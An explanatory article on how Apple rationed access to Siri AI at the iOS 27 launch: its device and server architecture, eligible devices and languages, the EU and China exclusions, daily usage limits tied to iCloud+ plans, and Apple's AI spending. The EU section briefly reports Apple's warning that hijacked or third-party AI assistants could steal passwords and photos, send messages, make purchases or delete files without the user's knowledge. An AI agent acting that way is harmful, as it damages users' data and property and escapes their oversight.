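# How Apple limited access to Siri AI at the iOS 27 launch

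## Siri AI and the servers it depends on

Siri AI is a rebuilt version of Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. Apple announced it on 8 June 2026, and it reached the public on 14 September 2026 with iOS 27, the new iPhone operating system. Siri AI is part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for its generative AI features.

To get Siri AI after installing iOS 27, a person needed a qualifying device, language and region, and had to opt in and join a waitlist. Apple also reserved the right to cap the use of features that run in data centres. By early December 2026 it had dropped the waitlist and was testing daily limits that rise with a customer's paid storage plan. Such limits exist because Siri AI runs partly on the user's device and partly on servers, and every request that reaches a server costs Apple money.

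### What Siri AI does

The older Siri mostly carried out single commands, such as calling a contact or setting an alarm. Apple improved it in small steps. By May 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *Tim Cook defends Siri during Apple earnings call*, it had a new interface and could answer follow-up questions and accept typed requests. It still could not search a user's mail for an answer and act on it.

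Siri AI, which Apple (2026) announced in June, lets users ask follow-up questions after almost any answer. A separate Siri app keeps past conversations and syncs them between devices. The assistant can draw on what Apple calls personal context, meaning the user's own messages, emails and photos, to find a restaurant a friend recommended or a hotel confirmation number in an old email. It can also read the screen and work across apps. If a text about a potluck dinner is open, the user can ask Siri what to bring and then have it add a recipe to the Notes app. Siri AI also fetches current information from the web to answer questions such as where to see the next solar eclipse.

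Apple had promised much of this two years earlier. When Apple (2024) introduced Apple Intelligence on 10 June 2024, one of its examples was a user asking when their mother's flight lands. Siri would find the flight details on the device and check them against live tracking. Observers expected the new Siri in iOS 18.4, in spring 2025, according to iDrop News' *When Will iOS 27’s New Siri AI Features Arrive?* (2026). Instead, Apple said on 7 March 2025 that the work would take "longer than we thought", in a statement reproduced in full in Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025). Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, told analysts much the same on 1 May. Both Daring Fireball and Tom's Guide took this to mean that the features would arrive in the autumn 2025 system releases, but they missed those too.

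Mike Rockwell, who leads the Siri team, later gave part of the reason in TechRadar's *This is how Apple built 'a Siri that’s profoundly more capable'* (2026). He said Apple had a first version working on top of the original Siri, but judged that it fell short and rebuilt the assistant from scratch. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced that they would work together on the underlying models, and Apple presented the finished product at its developer conference that June.

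### The path of a request

Hours after the June announcement, Apple's head of software Craig Federighi, Rockwell and two other executives explained the system to reporters. TechRadar reported on the talk, and 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* includes long extracts.

When a user speaks, a model on the device turns the speech into text. System software called the System Orchestrator then puts together a prompt, the text and other material that a language model works from. The orchestrator can draw on whatever is on the screen and on the Spotlight index, a searchable catalogue of the user's content. It can also use the App Toolbox, which gives access to actions inside apps. The index and the toolbox both run entirely on the device.

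Next, the orchestrator sends the prompt either to a model on the device or to a larger one on a server. Apple says in general terms that a request may leave the device when the model it needs demands more computing power than the device has, so users have no exact rule for predicting where a given request will go. They can check afterwards by exporting a report from the privacy settings that shows which requests Apple's servers processed. If the question concerns current events, a separate Apple service supplies the facts for the answer. Models on the device then produce Siri's voice.

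The servers are part of Private Cloud Compute, which Apple introduced in 2024 for requests too heavy for a phone or computer. Apple designed it to process requests without storing users' data or letting anyone, including Apple's own staff, access it. Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can check this. At first the system ran only in Apple's data centres, on its own chips, Apple silicon. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* explains that in June 2026 the company extended the system to machines in Google's data centres for its most demanding work. InfoQ (2026) calls this an expansion rather than a migration, since Apple's own servers keep running alongside Google's.

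### The models and Google's part in them

Apple calls the models that do this work Apple Foundation Models, or AFM. Apple lists five in the third generation, two for devices and three for servers. The sizes below are in parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training.

| Model | Where it runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core | On the device | General on-device work; 3 billion parameters |
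| AFM 3 Core Advanced | On the most capable recent devices | Expressive voices and more accurate dictation; 20 billion parameters |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple silicon | The standard server model |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple silicon | Making and editing images |
| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | NVIDIA processors in Google Cloud | Complex reasoning and tasks that use several tools |

AFM 3 Core Advanced is designed around the tight limits of a device. A conventional model of its size would need all 20 billion parameters in working memory at once, which is too much for a phone. Apple keeps the full model in the device's flash storage and loads only the parts that suit the request, so between 1 and 4 billion parameters are active at a time. Apple still sends the hardest tasks to servers.

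AFM 3 Cloud handles most of the server work. Amar Subramanya, Apple's vice president of AI, told reporters that Apple had optimised it for speed of response and "serving cost", the expense of running it for users. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is the stronger model. In Apple's own tests of models still in development, human graders were roughly 10 per cent more satisfied with its text answers than with those of AFM 3 Cloud, and 14 per cent more satisfied with its image understanding. These averages may understate the difference on long tasks, which Apple built the larger model to handle. AFM 3 Cloud Pro is also the only model in the family that does not run on Apple's chips. NVIDIA says it runs on its Blackwell graphics processors, a type of chip that much of the AI industry relies on.

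In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year arrangement under which Apple's next models would build on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology (Google, 2026). Federighi stressed in June that Siri AI does not contain the Gemini app, use the models that Google offers to its own customers, or rely on Google Search for its knowledge. According to Subramanya, Apple trained AFM 3 Cloud, the image model and the two on-device models on proprietary data, then refined them with outputs from Google's most advanced Gemini models. Subramanya said less about the origins of AFM 3 Cloud Pro, only that its quality is similar to that of those Gemini models and that Apple worked with Google and NVIDIA to put it into service.

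Google supplies model technology and, for the most demanding requests, the data centres, while Apple controls the software in those data centres and the assistant users see. Neither company has disclosed the price. The Express Tribune's *Apple partners with Google to power AI Siri using Gemini models* mentions earlier reports of about $1 billion a year.

### A timer and an errand

Apple separates "everyday" requests from "advanced" ones in the November 2026 version of its support pages, which Viticci quotes in *Apple Details Siri AI Daily Usage Limits for 2027*.

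To handle an everyday request like "Set a timer for 3 minutes", the device turns the speech into text and matches it to one action in one app, with one value to fill in. It doesn't need to look up or compose anything. Siri could do this long before Apple Intelligence existed, and a small model on the phone is more than enough for it.

One of Apple's advanced examples asks Siri to text a friend, Mark, the address of Annika's party and tell him when to leave home to get there on time. Apple has not published a trace of this request, but its description of the system allows a fair reconstruction. Siri has to find the invitation, which may be in an email or a message, and take the address and starting time from it. It then has to find the location of the user's home, estimate the travel time, and subtract that from the starting time. Finally, it has to write a message with both answers and send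 it. The result of each step determines the next, so the model has to plan a sequence and keep track of it. Engineers call this agentic tool use. Apple built AFM 3 Cloud Pro for this kind of work, though the lighter AFM 3 Cloud may be enough for this request. In either case, the device searches its own index and sends the text message, while a model in a data centre does the reasoning.

A third example from the same page, "Text Mark that Annika's party is at 123 Main Street", counts as an everyday request, although it involves the same app, friend and party. The user has already supplied the address, so Siri has nothing to work out. *Limits Coming to Apple Intelligence and Siri AI for Those Without iCloud+* (Hackett, 2026) notes that everyday tasks are exempt from Apple's usage limits. Apple does not state outright that such requests never reach a server, but it would have little reason to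 exempt them if they used much of its capacity.

### Why server capacity invites rationing

Once a company has written an ordinary phone feature, each use costs it almost nothing, because the feature runs on the customer's own chip and battery. A model that runs on servers has an ongoing cost, because each request uses data-centre machines and electricity that someone has to pay for. A processor must hold the model in memory and compute the answer piece by piece, and the capacity it uses for one request is unavailable for others at that moment.

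In 2024, Apple's image generator, Image Playground, ran on the device, and Apple advertised that people could experiment with "as many images as they want". The 2026 version produces photorealistic pictures with a model on Private Cloud Compute. In the press release that introduced it, Apple (2026) announced daily limits on some features, including image generation, "because they rely on powerful server models".

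Apple does not publish what a request costs. In a June newsletter quoted in iDrop News' *Will Apple Charge for Siri AI?* (2026), Bloomberg's Mark Gurman pointed to the "high costs of operating the servers" and said he expected Apple to limit the conversational features eventually. As a hypothetical example, if 250 million devices each sent four requests a day to a server, and each request cost a tenth of a US cent, the billion daily requests would cost $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. If the average user then sent ten times as many requests, the bill would also rise tenfold, but Apple's revenue would not rise with it because the feature is free.

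The number of Siri AI users is uncertain. Apple had more than 2.5 billion active devices in January 2026 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Apple’s blowout Q1 results are a reminder of what makes the company*), but many are too old for Siri AI. Kevan Parekh, the chief financial officer, said only that the share of phones able to run it was "growing". Automations can also add to demand, because they can send requests all day without anyone typing. Apple's list of server-based features includes the models available in Shortcuts, its tool for automating tasks, and those available to other companies' apps.

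Apple cannot add capacity immediately by spending more. At the time of the January results, AI data centres were buying so many memory chips that supplies were short and prices very high. Apple's privacy rules also limit its choices. TechRadar reports that NVIDIA's existing technology for protecting data on its processors did not meet Apple's requirements, so Apple and Google designed a stricter system around it. Apple also keeps a permanent record of all the Google hardware that belongs to Private Cloud Compute, so it cannot rent whatever machines are free when demand jumps. How much capacity it has reserved with Google is not public.

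A company in this position can let people in gradually, cap each person's use, or charge those who want more. A lack of money did not force Apple to do any of this, since it earned $42.1 billion in profit in the last quarter of 2025 alone. iDrop News observed that Apple has been willing to lose money on new services before, including its television business and the iPhone's satellite features, and suggested that the early talk of limits might be partly a way to manage expectations. A shortage of capacity is the better explanation for limiting access at a launch, but the wish for subscription income is at least as plausible a reason for a permanent paid tier.

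### The iCloud+ plans

Analysts had long predicted a separate subscription for Apple's AI features, perhaps at around $20 a month. Apple attached the extra access to iCloud+ instead, the paid version of its online storage service. Every Apple customer gets 5 GB of storage free, and iCloud+ adds more in five sizes. The US prices in Apple's *iCloud+ plans and pricing* were as follows in October 2026, the same as in June:

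| Storage | US price per month | Home security cameras supported |
|---|---|---|
| 50 GB | $0.99 | 1 |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 5 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Unlimited |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Unlimited |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Unlimited |

All five plans include privacy tools such as Hide My Email, and a subscriber can share any plan with up to five family members. Before any AI limits existed, Apple was already using the size of a customer's storage plan to set their camera allowance, which is a precedent for what it did with Siri AI.

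## June 2026: which devices, languages and regions qualified

Apple said in its press release of 8 June 2026 that Siri AI would require a recent device set to English. iPhone and iPad users in the European Union would not get it at launch, and neither would users in China. By November, Apple had added support for new hardware and five more languages, but both regional exclusions remained.

iOS 27 runs on the same phones as iOS 26, back to the iPhone 11 of 2019 and the second-generation iPhone SE of 2020, according to Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026). Siri AI needs an iPhone 15 Pro or later, so the owner of an iPhone 14, for example, can install iOS 27 but keeps the older Siri. The day after the release, MacRumors' *Reminder* (2026) explained the difference to readers who had updated their phones and could not find the new assistant.

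### Compatible devices

Siri AI requires the same hardware as the rest of Apple Intelligence. The table below combines the June list with the additions on Apple's availability page as of November. The last column shows which devices also run AFM 3 Core Advanced, the larger of Apple's two on-device models.

| Device | Minimum for Siri AI | Minimum for the larger on-device model |
|---|---|---|
| iPhone | iPhone 15 Pro or 15 Pro Max; all models from the iPhone 16 onwards, including the 16e, 17e, Air and Duo | iPhone Air, 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max, Duo and later Pro models |
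| iPad | iPad mini with an A17 Pro or A20 Pro chip; other iPads with an M1 chip or later | M4 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory |
| Mac | MacBook Neo (A18 Pro chip); other Macs with an M1 chip or later | M3 chip or later and at least 12 GB of memory |
| Vision Pro headset | All models | The model with the M5 chip |
| Apple Watch | Series 9, Ultra 2 or SE 3, or later, with an eligible iPhone | None |

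Apple released the folding iPhone Duo and the iPad mini with the A20 Pro chip in autumn 2026, after it published the first list. The iPhone 18 Pro, announced in September, qualifies because the list covers every model from the iPhone 16 onwards.

HotHardware's *Will Your Apple Device Run Siri AI?* lists the M1 Max as the minimum chip for the Mac Studio and the M2 Ultra for the Mac Pro. These were the first Apple-designed main processors in those machines. In practice, every Mac with an Apple main processor qualifies, and Intel Macs do not. People can also talk to Siri AI through AirPods or CarPlay, Apple's system for car dashboards, if their iPhone is eligible.

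### Why the iPhone 15 Pro qualifies and the iPhone 15 does not

Apple launched the iPhone 15 and the iPhone 15 Pro together in September 2023. Both can install iOS 27, but only the Pro can run Siri AI. The Pro has the A17 Pro chip, which was new that year, while the standard model has the A16 from the year before.

The June press release does not explain the cut-off, and Apple does not publish how much memory its iPhones have. A user's post on Apple's developer forum, *Apple Intelligence & Siri menu missing on Hong Kong iPhone 16e*, gives the requirement as an A17 Pro chip or later and 8 GB of memory. A forum post is weak evidence, but these figures fit the device list. The A17 Pro is the oldest iPhone chip on it, and every M-series Mac Apple has sold has had at least 8 GB. Independent specification lists put the iPhone 15 Pro at 8 GB and the iPhone 15 at 6 GB.

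Memory matters because a language model has to share it with the operating system and any open apps. AFM 3 Core, the smaller on-device model, has 3 billion parameters. At four bits each, a common level of compression, they would take up 1.5 GB, a quarter of the iPhone 15's memory. Without compression, at 16 bits each, they would take up all 6 GB.

A device's age matters less. A 2020 MacBook Air with an M1 chip can run Siri AI, although it is three years older than the iPhone 15.

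Apple executives gave a broader reason in June 2024, when the same cut-off first applied to Apple Intelligence. John Giannandrea, then Apple's head of AI, said at a live podcast recording that older devices could in theory run the models, but too slowly to be useful. He pointed to how fast data moves inside the device and to the size of its Neural Engine, the part of the chip that runs AI models.

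Siri AI relies partly on the device, which processes speech and searches the user's content. Apple could in principle let an iPhone 15, which lacks the on-device models, send every request to a server. That would send more requests, and probably more personal data, to Private Cloud Compute, and Apple would pay for processing that newer phones do themselves.

### The larger model and its extra features

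Most of the features Apple announced in June, including follow-up questions, personal context and reading the screen, work on every eligible device. The larger on-device model adds voices with adjustable expressiveness and pace. It also makes dictation more accurate and inserts punctuation, capital letters and formatting as the person speaks. For the Vision Pro with the M5 chip, Apple promises the model and the voices but does not mention the better dictation.

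The standard iPhone 17 does not get the larger model, although it went on sale alongside the iPhone 17 Pro. Apple sold the M3 MacBook Air with 8 GB or 16 GB of memory. Both versions run Siri AI, but only the 16 GB version meets the 12 GB minimum for the larger model. BGR's *How To Get Siri AI In The iOS 27 Public Beta* also gives 12 GB as the requirement for the expressive voices.

The larger model also takes up more storage. Apple says Apple Intelligence can need up to 14 GB of free space on devices that run the larger model, up to 8 GB on other iPhones, iPads, Macs and Vision Pros, and up to 1.5 GB on an Apple Watch. It may briefly need more during a software update, while the device downloads new models and removes old ones. 8 GB is about 6 per cent of the storage on a 128 GB iPhone 15 Pro.

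### Apple Watch

An Apple Watch can run Siri AI only if it is a Series 9, Ultra 2, SE 3 or later model and is paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI. A new Watch paired with an iPhone 15 does not qualify, and neither does a Series 8 paired with an iPhone 17 Pro. Cult of Mac called the Watch requirements "quite strict".

In June Apple said that the iPhone also had to be nearby. On its availability page, Apple now says only that some features require this. Workout Buddy, which gives spoken encouragement in English and Spanish during exercise, works without the phone nearby.

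### How many iPhones qualified, and the pressure to upgrade

Anurag Rana, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that more than half of the iPhones in use when Apple announced Siri AI did not support Apple Intelligence, which Siri AI requires, according to TechRepublic's *Siri AI Supported Devices*. Even fewer people could use Siri AI at launch, because many phones with the required hardware were in the EU or China or used a language other than English.

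Apple has a financial interest in the cut-off, since owners of older phones have to buy a new one to get Siri AI. TechRepublic described the launch as an early test of whether AI could persuade customers to upgrade. AARP's *Apple Gives Siri an AI Makeover, Unveils More Upgrades*, written for older Americans, said the "biggest bummer" was that some of the most promising AI features needed an iPhone Air or iPhone 17 Pro. This overstates the restriction, because most of Siri AI works on an iPhone 15 Pro. The article also said a smarter Siri "should help all models", but phones older than the 15 Pro do not get Siri AI.

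AARP also reported that Apple agreed to pay $250 million, without admitting wrongdoing, to settle claims that it had advertised AI features it never delivered. Some customers had therefore already bought a phone partly for an assistant that arrived two years later.

Apple says the hardware sets the limit. Greg Joswiak, its head of marketing, defended this position in 2024 at the same recording as Giannandrea. He argued that if the aim had been to sell new products, Apple would have restricted the features to its latest iPads and Macs as well. The argument has some force, because Apple supports Macs and iPads with the M1 chip, which dates from 2020. eWeek's *Apple Intelligence Cheat Sheet* also attributes the cut-off to unsuitable chips.

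The technical explanation for excluding the iPhone 15 is convincing but does not fully answer the complaint. Apple kept selling the iPhone 15 until September 2025, more than a year after announcing Apple Intelligence. People who bought one in that period got a phone that Apple already knew could not run its main new features.

### Languages and age

Siri AI launched only in English. Other Apple Intelligence features already worked in 16 languages, counting simplified and traditional Chinese separately. At Apple's event on 9 September, Lilian Rincon, its vice president of AI product marketing, said that French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish would follow in October, 9to5Mac reported. Apple announced them on 26 October, and *Apple Removes Siri AI Waitlist in iOS 27, Making Access Easier* (Vegvari, 2026) lists English and all five as supported in early November. German, Italian and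 Chinese were still missing.

The device and Siri must be set to the same supported language. An iPhone set to English with Siri set to French does not qualify, even though Siri AI supports both languages. After someone changes Siri's language, Apple Intelligence may stop working until the phone has downloaded the new language.

Apple's availability page does not give a minimum age.

### Mainland China

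Apple said in June that neither Siri AI nor the other new Apple Intelligence features would be available in China while it "works through regulatory requirements". It did not say which requirements or which authority it meant.

The availability page gives a more exact rule for Apple Intelligence as a whole. Access depends on where the customer bought the device, where they are and the region of their Apple Account.

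| Device bought in | User is in | Apple Account region | Apple Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | Anywhere | Any | Does not work |
| Another place | Mainland China | Mainland China | Does not work |
| Another place | Mainland China | Another place | Works |
| Another place | Outside mainland China | Mainland China | Works |

An American visiting Shanghai with a phone from home can therefore keep using Apple Intelligence. A Shanghai resident who bought a phone in Singapore but has a mainland Chinese account can use Apple Intelligence only on trips abroad. If the same person had bought the phone in Shanghai, Apple Intelligence would not work anywhere.

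Apple says phones already sold in mainland China will be able to activate a "core set" of features once Apple Intelligence becomes available there. The newer features, including Siri AI, may take longer, because Apple lists them separately as awaiting regulatory clearance.

### The European Union

The dispute in Europe concerns the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that sets obligations for "gatekeepers", very large technology companies whose platforms other businesses depend on. According to the European Commission, Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to let other companies use the same operating system features that its own services use. So if Siri AI can read the screen and act inside apps on an iPhone, a rival assistant must be able to do so too.

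Lefebvre (2026) points out in *Siri AI en Europe* that the rule applies to iOS and iPadOS but not to macOS and visionOS, which the EU has not designated as gatekeeper platforms. Apple therefore offers Siri AI on only some of its products in the EU.

#### Who is excluded

According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), the exclusion covers iPhones and iPads in all 27 EU member states. It also covers the Apple Watch, which needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. Both of Apple's statements of 8 June rule out the Watch, although iPhone in Canada's *Apple Details Siri AI Rollout, Beta Access and Regional Restrictions* (2026) lists it among the devices that would have Siri AI in the EU. Developers in the EU cannot test Siri AI features for their iPhone, iPad and Watch apps.

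Someone in Paris with an iPhone 17 Pro and a recent MacBook can use Siri AI on the laptop, and has been able to use it in French since October. The phone has the older Siri, but other new Apple Intelligence features work on it, including the photo-editing tools and the new Image Playground.

Apple does not say whether "users in the EU" means people who are there, live there or registered their account there. Reports from the test period suggest that the account matters most. BGR told testers that an EU Apple Account would make them ineligible, while one tester in Belgium reported getting Siri AI after signing in to the App Store with a US account. In the Apple developer forum thread *No Siri AI in visionOS 27 with a non-US Apple ID*, users reported that Vision Pro owners with French accounts could not get Siri AI, although Apple had promised it for that device in the EU. These reports concern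 test versions, and Apple may have changed the checks before release.

#### Apple's reasons and the Commission's reply

Apple argues that the DMA, as EU regulators interpret it, would force the company to give any virtual assistant direct access to private data and control over other apps. An outside assistant could then read and send messages, make purchases and open files without the user's continuing oversight. Apple also says security researchers have already hijacked AI systems to steal passwords and photos. Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads* reports that Joswiak told the French site Numerama that a third party could delete a user's photos or act inside their apps without their knowledge.

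Apple says it offered Trusted System Agent, an intermediary that would let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The Commission rejected this and, by Apple's account, every other proposal.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, replied the next day that "absolutely nothing in the DMA prohibits Apple from introducing new products" (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said the decision to withhold Siri AI was Apple's alone. According to him, Apple had failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and had instead asked for an exemption of at least 18 months. The Commission refused because no other assistant would have had an equal chance with iPhone users during that time.

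Apple and the Commission appear to be describing the same plan. Siri AI would have had full access to the iPhone from the first day, and its rivals would have caught up over the following year and a half. Apple regards the delay as the time it needs to open the system safely. The Commission regards it as a head start in a market where habits form early, which is the kind of advantage the law is meant to prevent.

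The Mac is the main difficulty for Apple's security argument. As Pixel Envy observes, macOS places relatively few restrictions on outside software, yet Apple is launching Siri AI there. Apple can reply that the iPhone was built to separate apps more strictly, so opening it to other assistants would remove a protection the Mac never had to the same degree. That is a good reason to design the access carefully, but it does not show that safe access is impossible, and Apple's own Trusted System Agent proposal depends on safe access being possible.

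The Commission has applied the same article to Google. In a decision of 16 July 2026, described in the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, it specified how Google must open 11 Android features to competing AI services. Such a decision is not a finding that the company broke the law, and it carries no fine.

#### Developments up to November 2026

The tone of the dispute softened over the summer and autumn. Tim Cook and Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held a video call on 30 June (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*). In August Apple still had no timetable, but by late October it was itself describing its work with the EU as constructive (mobiFlip, 2026, *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*). The German journalist Malte Kirchner heard at an Apple event that the situation was more hopeful than the company's official footnote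 suggested.

Siri AI was still unavailable on EU iPhones and iPads on 2 November. mobiFlip guesses that it will arrive with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027, and suspects that Apple used the DMA as a pretext while it finished the product and added languages such as German. Missing languages cannot be the whole explanation, because Siri AI has worked in English since launch and English-speaking Ireland is in the EU.

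The first Apple Intelligence features had a similar rollout. They reached iPhones outside the EU in October 2024 with iOS 18.1, and EU iPhones the following spring with iOS 18.4. Macs in the EU had them from the start. Apple has not given a date for Siri AI.

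## June and July 2026: Apple announces usage limits and Tim Cook points to iCloud+

Apple announced on 8 June 2026 that some Apple Intelligence features, "including image generation", would have daily usage limits, even for people whose device, language and region qualified. It attributed the limits to its reliance on large server models, and said customers with "most" iCloud+ plans would get more access. It did not say whether the limits applied to Siri AI, how large they were or which plans would provide more access.

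On 30 July Tim Cook told financial analysts that Apple would offer iCloud+ upgrades to people who wanted to use its AI heavily. He gave no price, threshold or date, and said Apple did not yet have a complete plan.

### The June announcement

Craig Federighi announced the limits towards the end of the AI part of Apple's conference keynote. According to Nonstrict's transcript, Apple had just shown new tools for web browsing, photo editing and image creation, which Federighi said would be free with the new software. He added that some had daily limits and that most iCloud+ plans offered more access. Axios (2026) attributed the daily limits to the heavy load on servers.

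Apple also described the limits in a session for app developers. Developers of apps with fewer than 2 million downloads can apply to use Apple's server model for free, but each user has a daily limit, which is higher for iCloud+ subscribers.

### Whether the limits applied to Siri AI

Federighi mentioned limits after he had finished presenting Siri AI, while he was discussing features in other apps. Apple did not mention usage limits or iCloud+ in the separate press release on Siri AI it published that day.

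However, Apple gave image generation only as an example, and its reason for the limits also applied to much of Siri AI. Another keynote presenter said that Siri's new ability to answer questions about what the camera sees uses models on Private Cloud Compute. In Apple's summary release, *WWDC26* (2026), the statement about limits covers "some Apple Intelligence features" and appears in a list of conditions that also deals with Siri AI.

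In the June newsletter quoted by iDrop News, Mark Gurman predicted that Siri's older functions and its on-device search of personal data would stay free and unlimited. He expected Apple to eventually limit conversations, general knowledge and generative features, and then charge for them. Roughly, the free features run on the device and the others run on servers. TechRadar's *‘I think we'll see a separate subscription’* reports that Gurman expected Apple to wait until it had convinced people that its AI was worth using.

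On 9 September, Apple confirmed in a support document that Siri AI was among the limited features, as MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported.

### Which plans counted, and for how much

Apple sells five iCloud+ plans, so "most" could mean three or four. MacRumors' *iCloud+ Subscribers Get Higher Apple Intelligence Usage Limits in iOS 27* suggested that only the cheapest plan, with 50 GB of storage, might not get the higher limits. iDrop News thought the three largest plans were very likely to get them but was unsure about the 200 GB plan. In the US, the next plan up cost $7 a month more than the 200 GB plan.

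In the same sentence, Apple said the plans with increased access "also include" AI features for home security cameras, such as written descriptions of video clips. According to MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27*, those camera features require a plan with at least 2 TB. If the same plans offer both benefits, "most" means the 2 TB, 6 TB and 12 TB plans. That is only an inference from one loosely worded sentence, and Apple did not confirm it in June or July.

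Apple did not publish a number for any of the limits. iDrop News suggested that Apple might not have chosen the numbers yet, because outside testers had been using the features for only a week and Apple still had to see how much load the features put on its servers.

This made the upgrade hard to value. After Cook's remarks, tbreak's *Siri AI May Tell Power Users* pointed out that storage customers know how many gigabytes they are buying, but Apple was offering an unspecified amount of extra AI use. The article advised readers not to buy a larger plan for the AI alone until Apple published the allowances.

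### Cook's answers on 30 July

Apple's executives take questions from financial analysts in a conference call after each quarter's results, and the call of 30 July was Cook's last as chief executive. *Tim Cook's last quarter as Apple CEO* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he announced his retirement in April and that John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, was due to replace him on 1 September. By the time of the call, developers had been testing Siri AI for seven weeks and members of the public for a few weeks.

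Snell (2026) published a full transcript in *One last time, this is Tim*. Michael Ng of Goldman Sachs asked what Apple had learned from the public test and whether Siri AI would increase iPhone sales over the holidays. He also asked how people's use of the test version affected Apple's thinking about the computing costs of processing requests and "the ability to recover some of those costs through iCloud Plus".

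Cook first said testers had responded enthusiastically. On costs, he said it was early and added, "I don't want to say that we have a complete plan for that." He expected some people to use the product a lot, so Apple would have "some kind of upgrade possibilities on iCloud Plus" that let them "buy up the stack", and would then see how many people upgraded.

"Buy up the stack" is business jargon that most naturally means paying for a higher product tier, in this case a larger iCloud+ plan. Ng had introduced both the idea of recovering costs and iCloud+ as the way to do it. Cook went along with this but did not say how much of the cost he expected upgrades to cover.

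Cook returned to the subject later in the call, in an answer that drew less attention. Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked whether Siri AI would force Apple to invest more heavily in equipment and data centres. Cook said Apple used both its own data centres and other companies', and that its spending on AI was growing. He added that people who used Siri AI a lot could "move up on an iCloud plan". He said it was "a bit uncertain at the moment" how the extra cost and income would balance out.

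The second answer is clearer than the first. Mohan had asked specifically about Siri AI, so Cook was not referring only to image generation. "Move up on an iCloud plan" also suggests that users would switch to a larger storage plan rather than buy a separate AI subscription.

### Whether heavy users would have to pay

Axios' *Tim Cook says heavy Siri users may have to pay extra* (2026) gave the common summary in its headline. The word "may" makes this a fair inference, since someone who reaches a daily limit can either wait for it to reset or, if Apple sells a larger allowance, pay for one.

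Cook said Apple would offer upgrades to people who wanted them, but he did not confirm that heavy use would require a paid plan. He also did not say where free use would end, and without that figure "heavy" has no definite meaning. Many people would need to pay if Apple allowed ten free requests a day, but hardly anyone would at 1,000.

Reports that day and soon after were often more careful than the headlines. MacRumors' *Apple Plans Paid iCloud+ Upgrades for Heavy AI Users* (2026) noted that Siri AI itself was still expected to be free. KNTS's *Apple may make heavy AI users pay through iCloud+* said that Cook had confirmed the approach Apple was considering but not the final price.

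### Old plan, add-on or new charge

Gurman said Cook's plan "isn't new" and dated it to the June conference. He added that 2 TB plans had higher limits for Siri AI and other Apple Intelligence features, which Apple had not officially confirmed. Techlicious' *Apple may charge extra for some Siri features*, by contrast, called Cook's remarks Apple's first on-the-record confirmation that it would charge for any part of the new Siri.

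In June, Apple linked higher limits to paid plans without naming Siri AI. Cook later made the connection to Siri AI in his answer to Mohan.

Ben Lovejoy was more worried in 9to5Mac's *Heavy Siri AI usage could cost more than we expected*. He had assumed that limits would rise with the size of the storage plan, so many existing subscribers would get more use at no extra cost. Cook's answer made him suspect that an iCloud+ subscription might only give people the right to buy an AI add-on. Lovejoy acknowledged that Cook's language was vague, but argued that Cook would have spoken more plainly if higher limits came with the subscription. MacRumors also thought Cook's comments might point to add-ons.

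At the end of July, the evidence favoured larger allowances with larger storage plans, the arrangement Apple was testing by early December. Apple had already promised more access with most of its existing plans, and Cook's answer to Mohan fits that promise. His phrase "some kind of upgrade possibilities" could also include an add-on separate from those plans, but he had said the plan was unfinished, which is a simpler explanation for the vague wording.

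Other coverage presented the news as Apple charging for something it had marketed as free. PhoneArena accepted that servers cost money but objected to the timing. Apple had promoted its AI since 2024 as a built-in reason to buy a newer iPhone, but began talking about charging only when the improved version was nearly ready. PhoneArena wanted Apple to publish the free limit before people bought new phones.

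Apple had mentioned paid access seven weeks earlier, moments after Federighi said the new app features would be free. Siri AI was also still in testing, so Apple was not taking a free product away from the public. The complaint about the missing limit is stronger, because anyone choosing a phone that August could not find out how much they could use its main new feature without paying.

The arrangement was already common. PhoneArena pointed out that Google and Samsung offer a limited free version of Gemini, with paid tiers above it, and Lovejoy compared Apple's approach to the subscriptions sold by chatbot companies.

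### Apple's spending on AI

Analysts were asking about costs because Apple spends far less on data centres than its largest rivals. The figures below, for April to June 2026, come from Shrivastava (2026), in *Apple postQ*.

| | Amount | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $109.4 billion | +16.4% |
| Services revenue | $30.7 billion | +12.1% |
| Research and development | $11.7 billion | +32.3% |
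| Capital expenditure | $2.5 billion | −29.1% |

Capital expenditure is money spent on assets that last for years, such as buildings and servers. At the same rate, Apple would spend about $10 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent company, expected to spend $195 billion to $205 billion in 2026, and Meta at least $130 billion, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple spent a record $11.73 billion in R&D during Q3 2026*.

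Oreskovic (2026) observed in *Tim Cook signed off on his final Apple earnings call* that investors had come to value Apple's restraint in spending. Alphabet's shares had fallen 7 per cent the week before, after it raised its forecast and reported its first negative free cash flow, meaning it had spent more cash than it brought in. A large data-centre programme for Siri AI would have weakened part of Apple's appeal to shareholders.

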